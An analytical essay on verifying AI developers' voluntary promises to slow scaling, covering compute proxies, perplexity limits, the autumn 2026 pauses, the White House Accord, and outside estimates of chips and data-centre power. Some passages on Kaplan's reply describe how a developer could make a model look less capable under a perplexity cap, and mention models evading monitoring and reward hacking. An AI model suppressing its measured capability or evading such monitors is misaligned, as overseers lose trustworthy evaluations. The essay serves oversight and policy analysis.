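# Can AI developers' voluntary promises to limit scaling be verified?

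## What developers promise, and what others need to see

A voluntary scaling promise is an AI developer's public commitment, not required by law, to limit how fast or how far it makes its models more capable. The company may promise to delay a training run, keep a finished model off the market, or slow its research. Developers have made such promises since 2023. They seldom attach a penalty for breaking them, and what they promise to do happens inside their own offices and data centres, so outsiders have mostly had to trust them. Verification means giving someone outside the company good grounds to believe that it is keeping its promise. How hard that is depends first on how developers build models.

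### How a model is made, and why outsiders watch compute

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current capability. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data. In later training, the developer has the model practise tasks such as programming, scores its answers, and adjusts it towards useful and safe behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. Customers use inference whenever they send a request, and the company's own researchers use it when they have the model write code or run experiments.

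All of this uses compute, or computing power, which developers measure in chips, chip-hours or total operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters on every token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

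Outsiders watch compute because it is physical and leaves traces that a new idea does not. A large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need power, cooling and a supplier. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, sees the industry's dependence on one very specific chip supply chain as significant leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI developers. But in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. Chips that run a model for customers one week can train its successor the next.

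Compute is also an imperfect proxy for capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined "scaling" to cover both more training compute and better algorithms. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a worked example. If compute grows threefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold, the "effective" scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Now suppose a company froze its compute and its algorithms went on improving at the same rate. It would still gain a factor of three each year, and after two years it would reach the ninefold gain that it would otherwise have reached in one. On these numbers the freeze halves the pace of progress, while an auditor who counted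 only chips would report a complete stop. (Experiments need compute too, so a real freeze would probably slow the algorithms somewhat. By how much is uncertain.)

Later training is even harder to quantify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to retesting a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. AI systems are now speeding up the algorithmic work as well. At each release, Anthropic tests how much its new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark caution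 against reading this as a speed-up of real training runs. Even so, a growing share of model improvement comes from work that barely shows in a count of chips.

### Three kinds of promise

A unilateral promise applies whatever other developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to taking in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to that of an employee) without waiting for rivals to do the same. To check a unilateral promise, an outsider needs facts about only one company. But such a promise has limited effect. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety, from dropping out of the race altogether. Burning a lead provides only as much time as the developer is ahead, and dropping out leaves the other companies to carry on as before.

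Other promises depend on a safety milestone. Around the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic described its policy as a set of if-then rules: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. To verify this kind of promise, a checker has to know what the company is doing, whether the model has the dangerous capabilities, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The last two can be matters of judgement.

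A developer can also make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. In the best-known example, from the June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. The wording is soft ("we expect"), and the pledge applies only once developers have systems for checking on one another, so Anthropic cannot breach it before then. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all three open.

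The value of such a pledge depends partly on the incentives behind it. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In his two-country example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country has good reason to rush if the other is rushing, but if the other is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. In a stag hunt, credible evidence that a rival is holding back can therefore be enough to change what a company does, while in a prisoner's dilemma, penalties would be needed as well. Carlsmith concedes that a competitor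 who does not believe in the risk will rush regardless.

### Who needs convincing, and what they can see

Rivals have the strongest reason to care whether a developer keeps its promises, but some of the poorest information. They see one another's released models and published documents. Anthropic's current policy includes some commitments that depend on what competitors do, and the company admits that it often will not know enough to tell whether the condition holds. Not knowing what rivals will do has had consequences before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

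Investors in a private company learn what it agrees to show them, usually in confidence. That may change somewhat, since according to Fortune (2026) both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public this year. A listed company must publish audited accounts, which show roughly what it spends on compute but little about how it uses the chips. Some investors would also prefer that the company break a promise to slow down.

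California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic (2026) notes in announcing version 3.0 of its policy. These frameworks describe what developers plan to do. Many people in the industry seem to think governments need more than this. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported in July on a statement by employees, including senior executives, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

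The public depends on what companies publish, and even Anthropic, which is among the more forthcoming, gives outsiders limited means to check its claims. Under its current policy, Anthropic issues a redacted Risk Report every three to six months. It must commission an outside review of a report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and also omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions for themselves. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for a review. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals and grades itself on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a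 goal on testing its own safeguards on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, using a comparison it designed and carried out itself. That may well be accurate, but readers can't verify it independently.

### Four questions to ask of any check

Anthropic treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run by chance has detected a breach, but finding nothing verifies compliance only if the inspector would probably have found a hidden run.

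Others also need to know how soon a breach would come to light. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a company that cheated unnoticed for a year could achieve an eightfold gain while honest rivals stood still. An annual audit might therefore reveal the breach far too late, even if its findings were accurate.

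Even a fairly accurate inspector can make more false accusations than true ones if few firms cheat. Suppose an inspector catches nine breaches in ten and wrongly flags an honest firm one time in twenty, and that one firm in twenty cheats. Out of 400 inspections, 20 would involve a cheat, and the inspector would catch 18 of them. The other 380 would involve honest firms, and the inspector would accuse 19 of those, so more than half of the accusations would be false. An honest firm inspected every quarter would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false accusation within two years, if the errors were independent. With only a handful of frontier developers, one such mistake could wreck an agreement.

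The evidence that would settle most disputes (training code, model designs, customers' data, security arrangements) is also what rivals and thieves would most like to have. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its reports to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. These grounds are reasonable, but they could also justify withholding the one fact that an outsider needs. Improving one aspect of a check usually makes another worse. Closer access lets a checker detect violations sooner but exposes more secrets, and a more sensitive test leads to more false accusations against honest firms.

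### The record of earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of whether AI companies do what they say. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. None of them limited scaling. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on each, using only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them; the whole team discussed the rest.

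The average score was 53%. OpenAI came highest with 83.3% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, lowest with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of learned parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there and the average was 17%. (The results section also gives 22.9% for this commitment, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

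These scores measure disclosure. Companies' conduct remains largely unknown, so the scores don't show that they kept about half their promises. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score badly. The scores can also overstate what companies did. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them, and recommend that future ones state in advance what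 evidence would count as fulfilment.

The history of Anthropic's policy bears more directly on scaling. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment to pause remained through version 2.2. Under that version, Anthropic would monitor a model's capabilities during pretraining, and if they matched those of a model that required stricter security, it would halt the run until that security was in place. Its chief executive and one designated officer decided whether the safeguards met the standard. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate.

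In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. One reason it gave was competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its other reason, which matters more for verification, was that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. If a developer with complete access to its own model cannot tell whether the model has crossed the line, an outside auditor has little hope of proving that it has.

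The commitments that replaced the promise depend largely on rivals. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety measures when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

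In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many close observers regarded the change as a broken commitment, and that some now thought labs' safety promises worthless. Fortune discussed the June call for a pause alongside the pledge that Anthropic had dropped four months earlier. Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had always described the policy as a living document, and that it made the change before reaching the levels where the old requirements would have become hardest to meet. Both sides have a point, since an auditor who compared the company's conduct with the text in force at the time might well have found no breach, but people who had relied on the earlier text still lost the commitment it contained. Anthropic's audience remembered this when the company made its promises of autumn 2026, including the pause in releasing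 new advanced models described by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

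## Writing a promise whose breach could be seen

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. If the company carried on, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the promise or its leaders still thought safe AI possible. It is also unclear whether "stop" refers to training, research or releases.

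Suppose a developer wrote this instead: "Before March 1, 2027, neither we nor any affiliate will start a training run of more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP on any chips, our own or rented. The auditor we name here will publish a finding." A single run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in February would break that promise. The promise limits a definite quantity, covers affiliates (companies under the same control) and rented chips, has an end date, and names an outside auditor to judge it. But it lacks a baseline, so a developer that had planned no run of that size before the summer could keep it without slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Any claim to have done that depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so the developer has to put its plan on record before it has a reason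 to change the plan.

An end date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from GovAI, ties the end to test results. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume only after they have put precautions in place and reached set safety thresholds. An outsider could in principle rerun the tests. But test results can be unclear, as Anthropic's were for biological weapons, so the promise should also settle whether an unclear result prolongs the pause or ends it. The pause would continue if the judge must certify that the developer has reached the threshold before work resumes, but would end if it lapses unless the judge objects.

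A scaling promise that names a judge would also need to give that judge access to records relevant to the quantity being limited and the freedom to publish an unwelcome answer. Amodei wants the law to require risk reports with independent audits, and thezvi asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

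### What a promise might limit

To check a promise about when a training run will start, an outsider would have to see jobs starting on the developer's clusters and know which one counts. Developers make smaller trial runs before a large one, and they can also continue training an existing model, so the promise needs a definition such as "the first run to pass 10^25 FLOP". A developer that does start late may still finish on the original date. A run planned for 90 days on 100,000 chips needs 9 million chip-days. If it starts 42 days late, the developer can complete it in the remaining 48 days with 187,500 chips (somewhat more in practice, since larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips). Researchers can also use the delay to improve the training method. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's worked example, six weeks of algorithmic progress would make the same chips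 about 13% more productive.

A cap on total FLOP applies no matter when the run starts. A checker with access can calculate the total from the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. For example, 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, take about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Without access, estimates can be badly off. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that pushed the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, far below what outsiders had assumed. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP as its threshold for a frontier model, and a cap at that figure would not have constrained most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The cap's drafters must also decide whether to count later training, failed runs, and the compute that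 other models use to generate training data.

Chips are easier to count than operations, because sellers, landlords and power companies also have records of them. But a developer that promised to limit how many chips it holds could move half of them from serving customers to research without changing the count.

The share of compute that goes to capabilities research is closer to what most people want a slowdown to reduce. To check it, an outsider needs internal records of each job's purpose and a rule for classifying ambiguous jobs. The share can also fall while the amount of compute used for capabilities research grows. A developer that devotes 60% of its 100,000 chips to this research uses 60,000. If it doubles its chips and cuts the share to 40%, it uses 80,000, a third more than before.

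Under a waiting period, a developer promises not to use a new model to help develop its successors for a fixed time after training ends. The checker needs to know when training ended and what staff and automated systems used the model for afterwards. Older models can still speed up research during the wait. If the developer would have spent that time testing the new model anyway, the rule changes little.

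Most of these limits also let unused progress build up, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. As soon as the limit ends, a developer can move chips back into capabilities research or start using a strong model it had held back. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained. That is a reason to write the terms for ending a promise as carefully as those for starting it, perhaps by raising the limit in steps.

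### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting something closer to capability itself. Developers would share common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

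To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Suppose these probabilities were 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4 for four consecutive tokens. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.92, and the average of these, 0.80, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Both numbers fall as the model's predictions improve.

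Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms (he does not state the base), the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the model at 0.76, and would reach about 50% at 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

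Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in nearly three years at the old rate, but in less than five months at the new one. How soon the limit would constrain the developer therefore depends on which rate would have continued without it.

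Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which rivals do not have. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses gains made outside pretraining, such as when reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half the remaining gap if the floor were 0.60, but less than a quarter if it were 0.40.

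As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, developers also split text into tokens differently. This changes the score. If a model's negative log-probabilities for a passage add up to 800 and its developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. A rival model with the same total over 800 longer tokens scores 1.00, though it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

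Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, partly because of evidence from OpenAI's own models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the practice on scored tasks that follows pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

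Kaplan also expects developers to game the number. Under a perplexity limit, a cheating developer would want its model to look worse, which is much easier to arrange than making it look better on an ordinary benchmark. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. A subtler change might escape notice. If a developer trained a model at 0.76 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its log-perplexity would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. An auditor might catch this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out what the developer had suppressed. It would still be arguable whether a developer was cheating if it switched to a different training objective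 for what may be good reasons.

Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this comparison. Drawing on Kaplan's reply, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

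Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a benchmark score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share many of his worries but would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, since developers could improve the standard over time. Their position seems right, because a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient, since a model with a high loss may also be capable.

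### Four statements from autumn 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses any new frontier model to help build its successors.

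In a statement published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused "training and evaluation of our most capable models" for safety and security work, which hurt its competitive position. It also proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers could raise as their safeguards improve.

| | Quantity | Baseline | Scope | End or exit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
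| Anthropic's delay | Start of pretraining | "November", with no day given | Its next model | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Days before a new model may do capabilities research | How soon staff used earlier models this way, which only internal records would show | Models that advance the frontier; safety, alignment and security work exempt | 14 days for each model; Anthropic may lengthen it | Anthropic, though an evaluator could rule on which work is exempt |
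| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation | None given | Its "most capable models" | Over; no dates given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no figure | OpenAI's published perplexity history | Every frontier developer, if they agree | A monitoring milestone, still undefined | None named |

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. They did not see the November plan and will have no way to tell when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone judges whether its safety work is good enough. A company whose chips had arrived late could present the slippage as restraint, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The named months also don't establish how long the delay is. If Anthropic had planned to start on November 25, a start on January 1 would come 37 days later, short of the six weeks it announced.

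But Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on October 26. Anthropic wrote there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. This was five weeks before the essay and before the original start date, so Anthropic did not invent the delay at the end of November to explain a missed deadline. The disclosure was listed among the risks to investors, for whom a delay was bad news, and a false statement there carries legal liability. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

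That makes it likely that there was a delay, but the prospectus wording is looser than the promise. If Anthropic had planned to start on November 10 and began on December 15, it would have waited "more than a month" and still broken its promise to wait until January. The disclosure also does not show that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

A developer could easily address part of this objection by filing its training schedule with an outside evaluator before it decides on any delay. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the schedule at that point, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. When the developer later released the schedule, anyone could check it against the code. The developer would have to publish only one hash per planned run, because otherwise it could prepare several schedules and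 reveal the convenient one. A company could still file an unrealistically early date so that it could claim a delay later, so an evaluator would have to compare the date with chip deliveries and the state of the training code.

The exit condition is even weaker, because outsiders can't observe whether a company is satisfied any more than they can observe what it believes. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports Amodei as saying that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total means little unless we know how serious the issues were, but Anthropic could have based a condition on the same work. For example, it could have promised not to start until an outside tester had confirmed that no known flaw would let an intruder reach the weights.

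The waiting period is the most precise of the four, because a record of one capabilities experiment using a new model on day nine would show a breach, though someone would have to see that record. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei makes no provision for anyone to check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. The wording also leaves room for argument. A model may be useful well before its training ends, so staff could use an intermediate version before the clock starts. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. And if an alignment team uses the new model to speed up training code shared across the company, capabilities researchers benefit too.

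Whether 14 days is long enough is a separate question. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its next frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on November 9. If models finished training at similar intervals, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time before the next one was finished. A 60-day wait would last longer than the whole interval.

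OpenAI's September pause is hard to assess because OpenAI described it after the event, in a single sentence. Without dates or the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a major run for a month or a few experiments for a weekend. OpenAI has been more specific about its internal controls. In early September, Fortune reported on its new monitoring tools, which should alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tools should pause the activity automatically. An auditor with the logs could check whether this happened for each alert.

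OpenAI has not yet set the limits it proposes, so it cannot break them. Pachocki mentions the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as one where new abilities can be expected, but does not propose it as a limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but he does not say how well it would have to work. OpenAI accepts that developers will need some judgement in interpreting shared standards, which makes the lack of a judge more of a problem. The company also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asks every frontier developer to make the same commitment. As with Amodei's promise to stop, outsiders cannot check this commitment until someone defines what losing control would look like.

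### The White House Accord

President Trump unveiled the autumn's broadest commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to "robust internal controls" over what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the arrangement. The accord does not limit scaling, so a signatory could train a model ten times larger than its last one and still comply.

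US law offers a useful test for an agreement of this sort. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and sometimes lets a deal go ahead if the parties accept conditions, such as keeping sensitive data in the country. Before accepting conditions, the committee must consider whether they are likely to be effective and whether it will be able to verify and monitor compliance and enforce the terms.

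The accord is not an effective way to slow AI development, because nothing in it concerns pace. It is better suited to catching dangerous behaviour by models. The companies specifically promise to ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways, and outsiders sometimes learn of such intrusions from the victims.

Verification is harder because the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer whose modest controls worked as designed could therefore pass when one with ambitious controls that sometimes failed might not. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits after passing different tests.

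The board committee gives each company a standing body to monitor compliance, which is more than the White House commitments of 2023 provided. But the internal team and the auditor report to that committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings, so rivals and the public may learn very little.

The accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The foreign-investment committee, by contrast, can fine a party that breaks its agreement.

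The signatories could fix some of this without waiting for a law. If each named its auditor and gave a date for publishing the first assessment, outsiders would at least notice if none appeared. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help. The companies could use those meetings to add a limit on scaling to the accord, though they would first have to agree on a number and on who measures it.

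## Counting the chips a developer can use

To judge whether a developer is limiting its training, outsiders first need to know how much it could train. They can estimate this without the developer's help. Sales and customs records show how many AI chips exist, where they went and, in most cases, who bought them. Permits, satellite images and power connections show how large each data centre is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, publishes both kinds of estimate and its methods.

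### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, usually called GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Records from a handful of companies would therefore cover nearly every chip. But these companies seldom publish unit sales, so analysts have to estimate them from revenue.

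Epoch AI explains in the *Methodology* for its sales data how it estimates the number of chips sold by Nvidia, the largest seller. It starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia reports for AI computing hardware, splits this among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price. The price makes a large difference to the result. Epoch AI puts revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) at about $126 billion up to October 2025, which means 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

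Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by that date. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. This is a fairly weak test of the model, because Epoch AI had used the same disclosure to adjust some of its Hopper prices. For most chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain and rely on indirect evidence.

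Chip sales are reported quarterly, and a sold chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. The cloud company CoreWeave once needed about three months to install delivered hardware but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Earlier that year, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months. Counting every sold chip as usable will therefore tend to overestimate the compute a developer has today, though a large overestimate will not usually last long.

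Customs records also show which country chips went to. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Country totals would help someone checking a treaty, but they do little to show how many chips each American developer has. Purchase records do more to identify the owner. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which analysts can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

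### Measuring data centres from outside

Permits often give the earliest details of a planned data centre. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, though increasingly it doesn't at the largest sites. Companies can also change their plans after filing them. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

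Satellite images show what the company has built. Analysts look for generators, an electrical substation and especially cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes a model that estimates cooling capacity in megawatts (MW) from the type, number and size of the fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For one building at Google's Omaha site, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model gives 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Analysts then divide the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone.

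The method depends on recognising the equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Thermal images and video from drones can help identify the equipment and establish whether a site has started operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for a second analyst to repeat the work.

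A site's power connection sets another upper limit on the number of chips it can run. Grid operators sometimes announce large new loads, and utilities know how much power each customer draws. But a developer can generate its own electricity. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found that the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had no utility power. Its owner had installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so an inspector who relied on utility bills would have missed one of the largest AI sites in the world. Data centres also use less power than their capacity allows. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

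Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a developer keeps its promise by running a site exactly at the cap, and errors fall evenly on both sides, about one estimate in ten would still put the site more than 40% over. Independent sources narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave total power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

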